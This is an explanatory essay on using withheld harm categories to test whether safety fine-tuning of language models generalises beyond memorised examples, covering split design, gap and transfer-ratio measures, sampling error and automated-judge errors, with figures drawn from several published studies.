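# Held-out category splits as a test of memorisation in safety fine-tuning

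## What it means to withhold a category

A held-out category split tests what a language model has learned from safety training. Researchers remove one whole category of harmful requests from the training data, train the model on the rest, and test it on the missing category. Many treat a good score as a sign that the model learned a general principle and did not just memorise examples.

Suppose a developer trains a model to decline requests for help with harassment. In one training example, a user asks for ways to ruin a co-worker's reputation, and the assistant declines and suggests raising real complaints through the proper channels. The developer then asks the model for a news story falsely claiming that an election was rigged, although no training example dealt with disinformation. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability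 of Ethical Personas*. Their starting model gave real help with 90.7% of misinformation requests. Versions trained on 500 harassment examples helped with 9.3% to 51.9%, depending on which of four ethical codes had shaped the example answers.

The match with the imagined case is inexact because Del Pinal and colleagues screened their harassment data only for chemical and biological content, so some misinformation may have remained. The co-worker prompt from their data shows how easily this could happen, since the starting model's reply opens with spreading rumours and making false accusations. In their strict tests, they trained on harassment and tested on chemical and biological requests, or trained on illegal acts and tested on misinformation.

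### Safety fine-tuning and its categories

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, where it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) started from a model with 137 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and a pretraining text of 2.49 trillion tokens from web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller, chosen set of data. Safety fine-tuning aims to make the model handle harmful or sensitive requests as its developers intend, which often means refusing to help, perhaps with a reason or a safer suggestion.

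Developers do safety fine-tuning in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on prompts paired with example answers, which makes it more likely to produce those answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scorer grades them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The scorer is often a second model trained on people's preferences between answers. To withhold a category from reinforcement learning, developers have to keep it out of both the prompts and the scorer's training data.

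To create example answers for training, Del Pinal and colleagues first had their starting model reply to a harmful prompt. A larger model then criticised the reply using a constitution, a short list of ethical articles, and rewrote it over three rounds, following a procedure called Constitutional AI. The prompt and the final rewrite became one training example. They trained each model on 1,000 examples, half of them ordinary helpful answers. Without these, declining would have been the right response to almost everything in the data.

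The *source model* is the model before safety fine-tuning, and it serves as the baseline for later measurements. This study deliberately used a "helpful-only" source model, because one that already refused most harmful requests would leave little to measure. A *narrow model* is trained on safety examples that leave out the category under test. In this study, all 500 examples came from a single category. A *broad model* gets the same amount of safety training, spread over all the categories. The *harmful-response rate* is the share of harmful requests to which a model gives real assistance. The judge, another language model, counted refusals, redirections and merely general information as safe.

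The categories come from lists that dataset builders draw up, and these lists differ. Del Pinal and colleagues sorted 240 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, under six headings: chemical and biological, cybercrime, harassment and bullying, illegal activities, misinformation, and a mixed group that includes dangerous advice and graphic violence. Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for unsafe text, uses narrower categories. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) reports separate results for Llama Guard's hazards, including violent crimes, defamation, privacy, hate, and suicide and self-harm. *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) scores harmfulness over 14 categories, while *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) puts hate and harassment under one heading when it balances its collection of harmful instructions.

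These differences affect what a split removes. A request for ways to ruin a co-worker's reputation is harassment on the HarmBench list and could well be defamation on Llama Guard's. A researcher who withholds "hate" from data sorted by Llama Guard's list may therefore leave many such prompts in training. A category is withheld only relative to a particular list, so a result on one list need not carry over to another.

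### Four things a model might have learned

A model that declines the co-worker prompt after training could have learned any of four things. It might have learned only the exact training prompts. It might also decline close variants, such as the same request with "colleague" for "co-worker". It might have learned a rule for the category, so that it also declines to help someone frighten a former partner with anonymous messages, a request that shares almost no wording with the training prompt. Or it might have learned a principle, a general reason that determines the right answer in cases absent from training, such as that one should not help people harm others. That principle also covers the fake election story. Because it is a reason rather than a list of topics, it also determines when the model should help, as with a teacher who wants to explain how election hoaxes spread.

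Each of the four predicts a different pattern across three kinds of test prompt. "As source" means the model answers as it would have without safety training.

| What the model learned | Training prompts | New prompts, trained category | Withheld category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact training prompts | Declines | As source | As source |
| Close variants too | Declines | Declines only those that resemble a training prompt | As source |
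| A rule for the category | Declines | Declines | As source |
| A principle covering all categories | Declines | Declines | Declines |

Memorisation means that a behaviour stays tied to particular training examples, including close variants of the exact prompts. Research on the subject usually uses this wider sense. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in language models, sets out a taxonomy that goes beyond verbatim text. The survey had found no research by then on memorisation of the data used in supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback.

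The rows describe how far the trained behaviour reaches, not everything the model has stored. A model may well have memorised its training prompts word for word and also learned a rule. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), a small model memorised facts about who was whose mother, and after further training on prompts about abuse, it used the same facts to answer who was abusing whom. So even if a model can recite its training data, its trained behaviour may still extend beyond that data.

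We cannot tell the four apart using the training prompts, since every row predicts a refusal there. The usual remedy in machine learning is a random test split, which means shuffling all the examples, setting some aside for testing and training on the rest. With safety data, this puts every category in both the training set and the test set. The test prompts are new, but they all come from trained categories, where a category rule and a principle predict the same thing. A model with six unrelated rules for six categories would score as well as a model with one principle behind all six, and a larger test set would not separate them.

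A random split can fail even at the easier task of telling memorisation from a rule. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, checked three popular sets of factual questions that had been split at random. None contained an exact duplicate, yet between 28% and 34% of the test questions had a paraphrase in the training data. In a sample of these pairs, 81% differed by only one or two words. BART, a language model they fine-tuned on the questions, scored 26.5% overall on one of the three sets. It scored 67.6% on questions with a paraphrase in the training data, 10.2% on new questions whose answers appeared in the training data, and 0.8% where both question and answer were new. A program that simply copied the answer to the most similar training question scored 26.7% on the same set.

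Lewis and colleagues were studying trivia, and refusal is easier to generalise than answers to questions a model was never taught. Still, harmful prompts come in families of near-copies, and a random split will scatter each family across training and test. Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, found that duplicates are not the only problem with random splits. On a task of spotting two swapped words, a model made 80% fewer errors than random guessing under a random split, but only 45% fewer on new samples of similar text.

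A withheld category separates a principle from the other three possibilities, because only a principle predicts refusal there. If a model fails on that category, though, the result alone reveals little about why. Suppose the harassment-trained model writes the fake election story as readily as its source model would. It may have only memorised 500 prompts, or it may have learned a reliable rule that covers harassment but no other category. Both would produce the same failure, but more varied harassment prompts would help in the first case, and only more categories would help in the second. Testing the model on new harassment prompts shows which explanation is correct.

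The design therefore needs both tests. The *held-out gap* is the narrow model's harmful-response rate on the withheld category minus its rate on new prompts from trained categories. Del Pinal and colleagues tested new prompts from a trained category by drawing their training prompts from one collection and their test prompts from HarmBench. On HarmBench's 21 harassment requests, the harassment-trained models gave harmful answers between 1.0% and 17.1% of the time, against 85.7% for the source model. Twenty-one prompts is a small test, but a drop that large on wording from another collection is hard to explain by recall of exact prompts.

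Success on a withheld category may have other explanations. A model that refuses every request would pass, and so would one whose source model already declined requests in that category.

### Where the design comes from

Computer vision researchers developed the basic idea in the 2010s as domain generalisation, which means learning from several kinds of data in order to do well on a kind never seen in training. For example, in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2017) gathered 9,991 images of seven things (dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person) in four styles (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches). A network trains on three of the styles and then has to recognise the same seven things in the fourth. They reasoned that a dog is a dog in any style. A network that relied on the texture of fur would do well on new photographs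 and badly on sketches.

The survey *Domain Generalization* (2021) calls this the leave-one-domain-out rule, and adds that the model must not be adapted to the new domain before it is tested. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) define the problem more formally in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. Each domain *d* is a set of examples drawn from its own probability distribution, and the learner sees domains 1 to *n* and must predict on domain *n* + 1. Since the learner has no data from that last domain, success depends on something that stays the same across all the domains, which the researcher has to assume exists. In a safety split, the researcher assumes that harassment and disinformation are wrong to assist for the same reason. If the model fails the test, it may not have learned that reason, or the two categories may have less in common than the researcher assumed.

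Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks under uniform conditions and found that plain training on the pooled domains matched or beat methods designed for domain generalization. Many earlier papers had not reported how they chose their training settings, so researchers may have chosen them by looking at the test domain. Anyone who trains several safety models and keeps the one with the lowest harmful-response rate on the withheld category makes the same mistake. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) pointed out that the standard definition also leaves out what a network may have learned in pretraining. This omission is a much larger problem for language models.

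The image studies changed the style of the pictures but kept the task the same. Harm categories differ in subject matter, so a safety split is closer to the work of Wei and colleagues at Google in 2021. They fine-tuned a model called FLAN on tasks phrased as instructions, such as translating a sentence or judging the sentiment of a review, to test whether it would follow instructions for tasks it had not practised. Some earlier work had counted a task as unseen if its dataset was new. Wei and colleagues thought this too lax, so they sorted 62 datasets into 12 clusters by type of task and counted a dataset as unseen only if training had included nothing from any cluster it belonged to. They therefore trained a separate model for each cluster they tested, leaving that cluster out of the training data. Where two clusters overlapped, they left out both. For example, a model tested on whether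 one sentence implies another was not trained on paraphrase either.

FLAN did better than the same model without instruction tuning on most of the withheld tasks, and its average score on them tended to rise as the number of training clusters grew. But when Wei and colleagues repeated the experiment with models of eight billion parameters or fewer, instruction tuning made performance on withheld tasks worse. They suggested that learning the training tasks had used up the small models' capacity. Training on the same data with the same split had opposite effects at different model sizes, so a held-out result depends on the model as much as on the training method.

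*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) reviews 449 papers on generalisation in language processing. It treats transfer across domains, transfer across tasks and robustness to misleading patterns in the data as separate kinds of generalisation, and a category split involves some of each.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained safety classifiers, which label prompts as malicious or benign but do not answer them, on 18 datasets. Fomin compared ordinary cross-validation, which mixes all the datasets, with a test that left one whole dataset out. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, one model's score fell from 0.996 under cross-validation to 0.912 with a dataset left out. The classifiers had partly learned to recognise where a prompt came from, which is an easy substitute for recognising an attack when a dataset is all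 malicious or all benign. Fomin notes that an earlier detector was tested on held-out types of attack, but its training and test prompts still came from the same datasets, which leaves this shortcut available. A withheld harm category can have the same problem if its prompts share a source, and so a house style, with the training prompts.

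## How to build the split and compute the gap

A split starts with a list of harm categories, and the length of the list affects how hard the test will be. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) sorts safety prompts into four categories (illicit, erotic, hate and sensitive). Withholding "illicit" would remove more than half of the safety prompts. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) uses eleven categories and a leftover group. With that list, a researcher could withhold fraud alone, which makes up 2.5% of the training prompts, but requests about economic harm and other illegal activity would stay in training.

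### From a list of categories to trained models

A person or, more often, a language model must then label every prompt. These labels determine what the test covers, whatever the category is called. For example, Del Pinal and colleagues' chemical and biological harm category includes a prompt about where to buy party drugs.

The split has to exclude prompts that belong to both a trained category and the withheld one, which can leave too few to work with. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), which prunes a network (deletes some of its parameters) instead of fine-tuning it, compared two categories only if at least 50 prompts remained after this step. Pruning with fewer prompts often made the model worse in general.

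The example answers need checking too. Kumar and colleagues drew their training data from two widely used public collections of paired answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. A language model rated 82.2% of the preferred answers in one collection unsafe, because the annotators there had only picked the safer of two answers. It rated 87.2% of the rejected answers in the other collection safe, because "rejected" there meant less helpful. Kumar and colleagues kept only 10,931 of the 92,840 pairs. Training on the discarded pairs could teach a model to assist with harm in the trained categories, and a comparison with a withheld category would then mean very little.

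The withheld category should have plenty of prompts, and the source model should usually help with them. Kumar and colleagues trained models in two different ways, and both gave harmful answers to 0.0% of requests about child sexual abuse, although the category made up under 1% of the training prompts. Training on other categories may have carried over, or the source models may have declined such requests already. Only the source models' own rate of harmful answers in that category would show which explanation is right. Del Pinal and colleagues avoided this problem by using a helpful-only source model.

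The next step is to train the narrow and broad models, which need equal amounts of safety data. If a researcher only deletes the withheld category, the narrow model gets fewer examples, and that could explain a worse score. The usual solution is to replace the deleted examples with more from the trained categories. With 600 safety examples and six categories, the broad model would get 100 from each category, and the narrow model 120 from each of the remaining five.

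This gives the narrow model a slight advantage on the trained categories, though it may make little difference. Del Pinal and colleagues tested the most extreme version of the swap by training models on a single category, but the models trained only on harassment did no better overall on new harassment prompts than the broad models, which gave harmful answers 1.0% to 10.5% of the time.

Everything else should match, including the source model, the ordinary helpful examples and the training settings. A researcher can choose the settings on a separate validation set that contains only trained categories, to avoid the mistake that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected in work on images. Kumar and colleagues kept 1,093 pairs for validation and dropped any training pair whose prompt also appeared in the validation or test set.

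The researcher then gives all three models the same new prompts from the trained and withheld categories. The narrow model also gets its own training prompts, and all three should get some harmless prompts, since a model that refuses everything has a gap of zero. The researcher then repeats this with another category withheld. Each round needs a new narrow model but can reuse the broad one. With six categories, this takes seven training runs, or 21 if the researcher trains each model three times to see how much the results vary. Few studies do this many runs. Del Pinal and colleagues tried two pairs of categories and list this among their limitations.

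### Three measures and what each one answers

Suppose the models in an invented experiment have these harmful-response rates, where A is a trained category and B is the withheld one:

| Model | A, training prompts | A, new prompts | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | – | 90% | 80% |
| Narrow | 2% | 5% | 25% |
| Broad | – | 6% | 10% |

The narrow model does slightly worse on new prompts from A (5%) than on the prompts it trained on (2%). That difference is small compared with the drop from the source model's 90%, so the model has learned much more about A than the exact prompts it trained on.

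The held-out gap is the narrow model's rate of harmful help on B minus its rate on new prompts from A, which is 25 − 5 = 20 points. It measures how much more often this model gives harmful help when a request falls outside the categories it trained on. It doesn't show why, because B may be harder. Harmful requests in some categories look innocent, and models make mistakes on them even after direct training.

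The broad model was trained on both categories and still has a gap of 10 − 6 = 4 points. Subtracting this from the narrow model's gap gives the *corrected gap*, 20 − 4 = 16 points, which estimates how much of the narrow model's gap comes from withholding B. We get the same 16 points by adding how much worse the narrow model does than the broad one on B (15 points) to how much better it does on A (1 point, perhaps because it saw more examples of A).

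The *transfer ratio* is the narrow model's improvement on B divided by the broad model's. The rate on B fell from 80% to 25% with the narrow model, a drop of 55 points, and to 10% with the broad model, a drop of 70 points. The ratio is 55/70, or about 0.79, so training without B achieved roughly four-fifths of the improvement that training with B achieved. A ratio of 0 means that nothing carried over to B, and a ratio of 1 means that training on examples from B would have added nothing.

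Only the transfer ratio uses the source model, so it can lead to a different conclusion from the gap and the corrected gap. If the source model had helped with 30% of requests in B instead of 80%, with all other figures unchanged, the gap would still be 20 points and the corrected gap 16. But the narrow model would have improved by only 5 points where the broad model improved by 20, for a ratio of 0.25. Most of the narrow model's apparent safety on B would have been there before training. The ratio becomes erratic when the broad model barely improves on the source model, because the denominator is then close to zero.

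The table below shows how far the measures can diverge, calculated from the rates that Del Pinal and colleagues published for each category. They used four constitutions: consequentialist (judging acts by their outcomes), deontological (by fixed duties), virtue (by good character) and subordinate (deferring to humans). They trained the narrow models in the upper half of the table on illegal activities and those in the lower half on harassment.

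| Withheld category | Constitution | Held-out gap (points) | Corrected gap (points) | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Virtue | 6.1 | 4.6 | 0.89 |
| Misinformation | Deontological | 5.4 | 9.6 | 0.86 |
| Misinformation | Consequentialist | 16.1 | 15.8 | 0.78 |
| Misinformation | Subordinate | 15.3 | 3.3 | 0.93 |
| Chemical and biological | Virtue | 43.3 | 35.7 | 0.60 |
| Chemical and biological | Deontological | 32.9 | 26.3 | 0.68 |
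| Chemical and biological | Consequentialist | 29.0 | 19.0 | 0.78 |
| Chemical and biological | Subordinate | 27.2 | 27.2 | 0.61 |

On misinformation, the raw gap is about 16 points for the consequentialist model and 15 for the subordinate model. The correction barely changes the consequentialist gap but removes most of the subordinate one. Training under the subordinate constitution works badly on misinformation even when the examples are included, since the broad model trained on them and still helped with 24.1% of such requests. The missing examples therefore explain little of the narrow model's 28.9%.

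A small raw gap can also come from doing badly on the trained category. The narrow virtue and subordinate models both gave harmful answers to 44.3% of chemical and biological requests. The subordinate model's gap is 16 points smaller only because it also failed on 17.1% of the new harassment prompts, compared with 1.0% for the virtue model. Their transfer ratios were 0.60 and 0.61, so there was no real difference in how much carried over. Ranking by raw gap alone would have put the subordinate model first of the four on this test. Publishing the underlying rates is safer because readers can compute all three measures from them.

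### When points and proportions disagree

A gap in percentage points can shrink even when the relation between two categories hardly changes. In one example, Kumar and colleagues asked whether models learn safety better when the training examples run from easy to hard, an approach called curriculum learning. Their baseline, direct preference optimisation, took pairs of safe and unsafe answers in random order and made the safe answer in each pair more likely relative to the unsafe one.

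The paper's own method first has the source model answer each prompt. It then scores each pair of safe and unsafe answers by how much more the model's answer resembles the safe one, and pairs with higher scores count as easier. The method sorts the pairs by this score, divides them into three stages, and gradually introduces harder pairs within each stage. After each stage, the partly trained model becomes the reference against which training measures change. The paper applies both methods to the same data, using versions of three models with eight or nine billion parameters that lack their built-in refusals.

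Kumar and colleagues then divided the test prompts by how common their category was in training. Categories that each made up under 5% of the training prompts accounted for 14% of training but 39% of the test. The harmful-response rates, pooled over the three models, were as follows:

| Categories | Random order | Easy to hard | Fall in points | Fall as a proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-represented in training | 29.7% | 7.5% | 22.2 | 75% |
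| Well represented in training | 16.5% | 4.4% | 12.1 | 73% |

Kumar and colleagues emphasise the change in percentage points and conclude that the gain is largest where training coverage is thinnest. The under-represented categories did improve nearly twice as much in percentage points, but both groups improved by almost the same proportion, with about three-quarters of the harmful answers gone from each. The difference between the groups fell from 13.2 points to 3.1, while the ratio of their failure rates barely changed. Models trained in random order failed 1.8 times as often on the under-represented categories as on the others, and models trained with the curriculum failed 1.7 times as often.

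Percentage points are the better measure of how many harmful answers users would receive, because 22 fewer per hundred requests is a bigger benefit than 12 fewer. Proportions are more informative about whether the curriculum helps models extend what they learned to unfamiliar categories. They give little support to that idea, because a method that removed three-quarters of all failures, in familiar and unfamiliar categories alike, would have produced nearly the same table.

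Across individual categories, too, a category's share of the training prompts poorly predicts how much the curriculum helped with it. Fraud made up 2.5% of the prompts, and its rate of harmful answers fell by 88%, from 36.2% to 4.5%. The rate also fell by 88% for illegal activity, the second-largest category at 26.1% of the prompts, but by only 46% for privacy violations, which made up 10%.

The under-represented categories still appeared in training. Malware and cyberattacks made up 2.1% of the prompts, which would be around 150 of the roughly 7,400 pairs each model trained on. Even a few dozen examples might be enough to teach a rule for a category, so the study is not a held-out category test. The 29.7% is not a source-model rate because it comes from models that had already been through ordinary safety training. The figures therefore compare two training methods and cannot give a transfer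 ratio.

### Sampling error and the number of categories

Suppose the 25% in the invented example came from 100 prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a yes-or-no rate as the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the rate and *n* is the number of prompts. Here the standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 100), or 4.3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the model's true rate on prompts of this kind could plausibly be between 16.5% and 33.5%.

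Each measure combines several such rates, so it carries the error of all of them. If every rate in the example rests on 100 prompts and the errors are independent, the intervals are about 10 to 30 points for the held-out gap of 20, 4 to 28 points for the corrected gap of 16, and 0.65 to 0.93 for the transfer ratio. Researchers can narrow some of these intervals without running more prompts by comparing the narrow and broad models prompt by prompt, as Miller recommends. Both models answer the same prompts and often fail on the same ones, so this comparison removes the variation they share.

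The formula is unreliable on small tests with rates near zero. One of the narrow models in the study by Del Pinal and colleagues gave no harmful answers on the 21 harassment prompts, so the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. But a model with a true rate of 13% would give no harmful answers on 21 independent prompts about one time in twenty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against intervals built from this standard error, which rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. It also found that bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the results, perform poorly, and it recommends Bayesian intervals or more suitable classical ones.

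Sampling several answers to the same prompt helps less than it seems to. Del Pinal and colleagues took five answers to each prompt. They correctly computed their confidence intervals by resampling prompts, but their significance tests counted the five answers as separate trials. Miller warns against this because answers to the same prompt are not independent.

Correlation among a prompt's five answers makes no difference to the main finding, since the narrow models are dozens of points safer than the source model, but it matters for the ranking of the constitutions. On withheld misinformation, the consequentialist model failed 24.4% of the time and the deontological model 15.2%. If all 270 answers per model were independent, that difference would be 2.7 standard errors, which is significant. If each prompt's five answers always agreed, the effective sample would be 54 prompts and the difference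 only 1.2 standard errors. The true figure is somewhere between the two, and comparing the models prompt by prompt might still show a significant difference.

Near-copies among the prompts cause the same problem. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after allowing for the grouping, against 0.44 without it. A standard error three times as large is what a ninth as many independent questions would give. Similarly, 100 harmful prompts that vary a dozen ideas may provide little more information than a dozen prompts. The remedy is to treat each family of near-copies as a unit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions together with all their paraphrases, and *evalci* (2026) provides a software library that computes clustered standard errors.

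In a category split, the same reasoning extends to whole categories. The test is meant to show whether safety training carries over to the categories it left out, not just to one such as misinformation, so the unit is the category. More prompts from B give a better estimate of the rate on B, but they don't help estimate how the model would have done if the researcher had withheld C instead. Miller writes that in the extreme case, where all the scores in a group move together, each group "acts as a single independent observation".

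If rates vary across withheld categories with a standard deviation of 10 points, 100 prompts from a single category give a standard error of about 10.9 points for the estimated average over categories. With 10,000 prompts from that category, the standard error is still 10.0. Spreading the original 100 prompts over five withheld categories, 20 from each, reduces it to 6.2. Adding categories therefore improves the estimate more than adding thousands of prompts to one category, although using five categories requires five narrow models.

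Ten points may well be too low. The virtue model trained on harassment gave harmful answers to 44.3% of chemical and biological requests, 37.3% of cybercrime requests, 9.3% of misinformation requests and 2.2% of requests in the mixed group that includes dangerous advice. Even allowing for some coverage of the unscreened categories in training, a researcher who picked one of these categories at random could have reached very different conclusions depending on the category. A study that withholds only one category cannot estimate this variation, so its confidence interval cannot include it.

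Withholding each category in turn, a leave-one-out design, is the best available approach, but the category lists are short, so it may yield only six or a dozen observations. The narrow models also share most of their training data, so the effective number of independent observations is even smaller.

Results also vary by chance between training runs. Kumar and colleagues trained each model three times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values of the trainable weights and the order of the examples. For one model under the random-order method, the harmful-response rate on one benchmark averaged 45.9% with a standard deviation of 10.3 points, more than twice the sampling error for 100 prompts at a 25% rate. For another model on the same benchmark, the standard deviation was only 0.2 points, so there is no typical value to assume. If a study trains each model only once,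 part of the gap between narrow and broad may come from the seed.

### Errors by the automated judge

All these calculations assume that the harmful-response rates are accurate, but the rates usually depend on a language model to classify answers as harmful or safe. Kumar and colleagues tested their judge model by comparing its labels for 200 answers with those of two people, who saw only the prompt and the answer. The judge's labels matched 93% of theirs. Of its 14 errors, 13 were harmful answers classified as safe, so Kumar and colleagues conclude that their published rates are slightly too low.

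"Mild" may be an understatement. The sample contained 100 answers that the judge had called harmful and 100 it had called safe, so it had wrongly passed 13 of the 100 "safe" answers. If the same error rate held for the models trained from easy to hard, a measured rate of 4.4% would correspond to a true rate of about 17%. The error rate is probably lower for those models, because a third of the sample came from models without safety training, whose answers are more often harmful. Still, 93% agreement can leave a low harmful-response rate very uncertain.

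In other settings judges make the opposite mistake and flag harmless answers as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers that one automated judge had flagged as harmful, most of them produced under attacks designed to defeat a model's safety training. People rated only 1,437 harmful. Four other judges did little better than chance on balanced samples of these answers, and their accuracy varied with the category of harm and the model that wrote the answer. On requests without an attack, one judge was right about 45% of one model's answers and 58% of another's. These cases are unusually hard because one judge had already flagged every answer, usually wrongly. An ordinary held-out test would contain many plain refusals, which are easy to score. Adding more judges does not reliably fix the problem, since on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously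 and were still wrong.

Judge errors are most dangerous to a held-out test when they differ between the things being compared. Suppose the judge in the invented example never flags a safe answer and catches every harmful answer in category A, but catches only 90% of those in B, perhaps because subtle propaganda is harder to spot than open threats. The narrow model's true rate on B is then 27.8%, rather than the measured 25%. The held-out gap grows from 20 points to about 23, and the corrected gap from 16 to about 18. The transfer ratio stays at 0.79 because all its rates come from B, and the judge's error lowers them all by the same factor.

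That protection disappears if the judge also treats the models differently. Safety training changes the style of a model's answers, and a narrow model might surround harmful content with warnings that mislead the judge. If the judge caught only 70% of the narrow model's harmful answers on B and 90% of the other models', the true transfer ratio would be 0.68.

Researchers can correct for such errors if they know how often the judge makes them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses two quantities, here the judge's sensitivity (the share of harmful answers it flags) and specificity (the share of safe answers it passes). The corrected rate of harmful answers is (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1). Researchers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a sample that people have labelled, and the confidence interval should allow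 for the size of that sample.

One labelled sample for the whole study may not be enough. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using the same correction for different models needs justification, and that when two models score nearly the same, even a small remaining bias can make the worse one look better. For a category split, the safer approach is to have people label some answers from each of the three models in each category, without knowing which model wrote them. At 100 answers per model per category, two categories require 600 labels, and each additional withheld category adds 300.

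## The view that transfer shows a learned principle

A model that had only memorised its training examples would respond to requests in a withheld category much as its source model did. If the fine-tuned model helps with far fewer of those requests, the training must have taught it something more general, which many researchers conclude is a principle.

Two groups made versions of this argument in 2026. Del Pinal and colleagues write of their two withheld categories that "the alignment transfers rather than being memorized". Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* that rewarding good behaviour in medical conversations improved behaviour in unrelated domains. They concluded that such training can change a model's behaviour generally, "rather than only teaching local heuristics for the training distribution".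 Local heuristics here are rules of thumb that work only on material like the training data.

### From a low rate to a principle

The case against memorisation is strongest when the source model almost always complies with harmful requests in the withheld category. Without a baseline, a safety score mixes behaviour the model already had with behaviour that training produced, a point *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) makes about harmful fine-tuning. Suppose the source model gives harmful answers to 41 of 42 requests in the withheld category, and a model trained on other categories gives them to 19. If training had affected only the training prompts and their close variants, the second number would also be about 41, and chance cannot plausibly explain a drop to 19.

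Showing that the model learned a principle is harder than ruling out memorisation, because a result supports every explanation that predicted it. Suppose a reader considers three explanations equally likely: the model memorised its examples, it became wary of anything that sounds dangerous, or it learned a principle about harm. By Bayes' rule, the reader multiplies the probability of each explanation by how likely the result would be if that explanation were true, then rescales the three products so that they add up to one. The result would be very unlikely under memorisation, so the probability of that explanation falls to almost zero. If wariness and a principle predicted the result equally well, each rises from a third to about a half. The reader is now more confident that the model learned a principle, but has no more reason than before to prefer that explanation to wariness.

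A single low rate on held-out categories cannot show whether the model learned a principle. It may be more informative to look at which categories the training affects, and whether its effect depends on the subject of the examples or on the reasons they include.

### Training on harassment or on illegal acts

Del Pinal and colleagues asked whether some ethical codes extend to new cases better than others. They call this projectability, after the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who asked which patterns in past observations we are entitled to extend to future ones. A model trained on a code might be very safe on familiar kinds of request but much less safe on requests nobody foresaw. In the experiment, the withheld category stands in for unforeseen requests.

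The researchers started with Mistral 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, which they had fine-tuned on Alpaca, a public set of instructions with helpful answers. From it they trained twelve models. Each of the four constitutions had one broad model, one trained only on harassment and one trained only on illegal acts. They set aside a tenth of each model's 1,000 examples and made three training passes over the rest.

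The safety examples contain reasons as well as refusals. For instance, the answers from all four constitutions refuse to help ruin a co-worker's reputation, but they give different reasons. The consequentialist answer warns of lost trust within the team, the deontological one appeals to the co-worker's dignity and rights, and the virtue one appeals to honesty and integrity. The subordinate answer mentions the stability of the workplace and suggests talking to a manager. A model that is trained on hundreds of such answers, with the same kind of reason applied to many different situations, could plausibly learn the reason itself.

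The model that wrote these answers, Hermes 3, has 405 billion parameters and only light safety training. Del Pinal and colleagues chose it because the standards learned by a heavily safety-trained model might have influenced the examples.

The following harmful-response rates come from their tests on HarmBench. The source model's rate is in brackets, and each row below it shows what the four models had trained on.

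| Test requests | Training category | Virtue | Deontological | Consequentialist | Subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 240 (source 92.1%) | All (broad) | 4.4% | 6.3% | 7.8% | 15.8% |
| All 240 | Harassment | 22.0% | 22.8% | 18.5% | 35.8% |
| All 240 | Illegal acts | 9.5% | 10.2% | 13.3% | 19.4% |
| Chemical and biological (source 97.6%) | All (broad) | 8.6% | 7.6% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| Chemical and biological | Harassment | 44.3% | 36.7% | 31.9% | 44.3% |
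| Misinformation (source 90.7%) | All (broad) | 4.1% | 3.0% | 5.2% | 24.1% |
| Misinformation | Illegal acts | 13.3% | 15.2% | 24.4% | 28.9% |

Every narrow model was much safer than the source model. Even the least safe, the subordinate model trained on harassment, gave harmful answers about 56 points less often. That overall figure includes harassment and several categories that the researchers did not screen out of the training data, so the strict tests on chemical and biological requests and on misinformation are better evidence.

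Memorised answers do not plausibly explain the results of the strict tests, where the smallest fall in the rate of harmful answers was 53 points, from 97.6% to 44.3%. That fall is more than six standard errors, even if we count each of the 42 prompts once instead of five times. Judge errors could explain it only if the judge missed over half of the narrow models' harmful answers while catching nearly all of the source model's.

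The transfer was incomplete, however. Averaged over the four constitutions, the transfer ratio was 0.67 for chemical and biological requests and 0.86 for misinformation. Defenders of the principle view can reply that a model may have learned a principle and still fail to identify the requests it covers. A harmful request about a chemical reaction may look like homework, and a small model trained on harassment has not been trained to distinguish them.

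The model could also reach a rate of 44.3% by giving a harmful answer to every prompt a little under half the time, as if it held the principle weakly, or by always declining some prompts and always answering others. The second pattern would suggest a narrower rule that covers, say, poisoning someone but not making a dangerous compound. The published averages don't distinguish these patterns, but the underlying data could, because Del Pinal and colleagues sampled five answers to each prompt.

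### How far each training category reached

The published rates also give transfer ratios for categories outside the strict tests. Each figure below is the average over the four constitutions, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

| Tested category | Trained on harassment | Trained on illegal acts |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | 0.67 (0.60–0.78), strict test | 1.01 (0.96–1.06) |
| Cybercrime | 0.74 (0.62–0.85) | 0.96 (0.90–1.02) |
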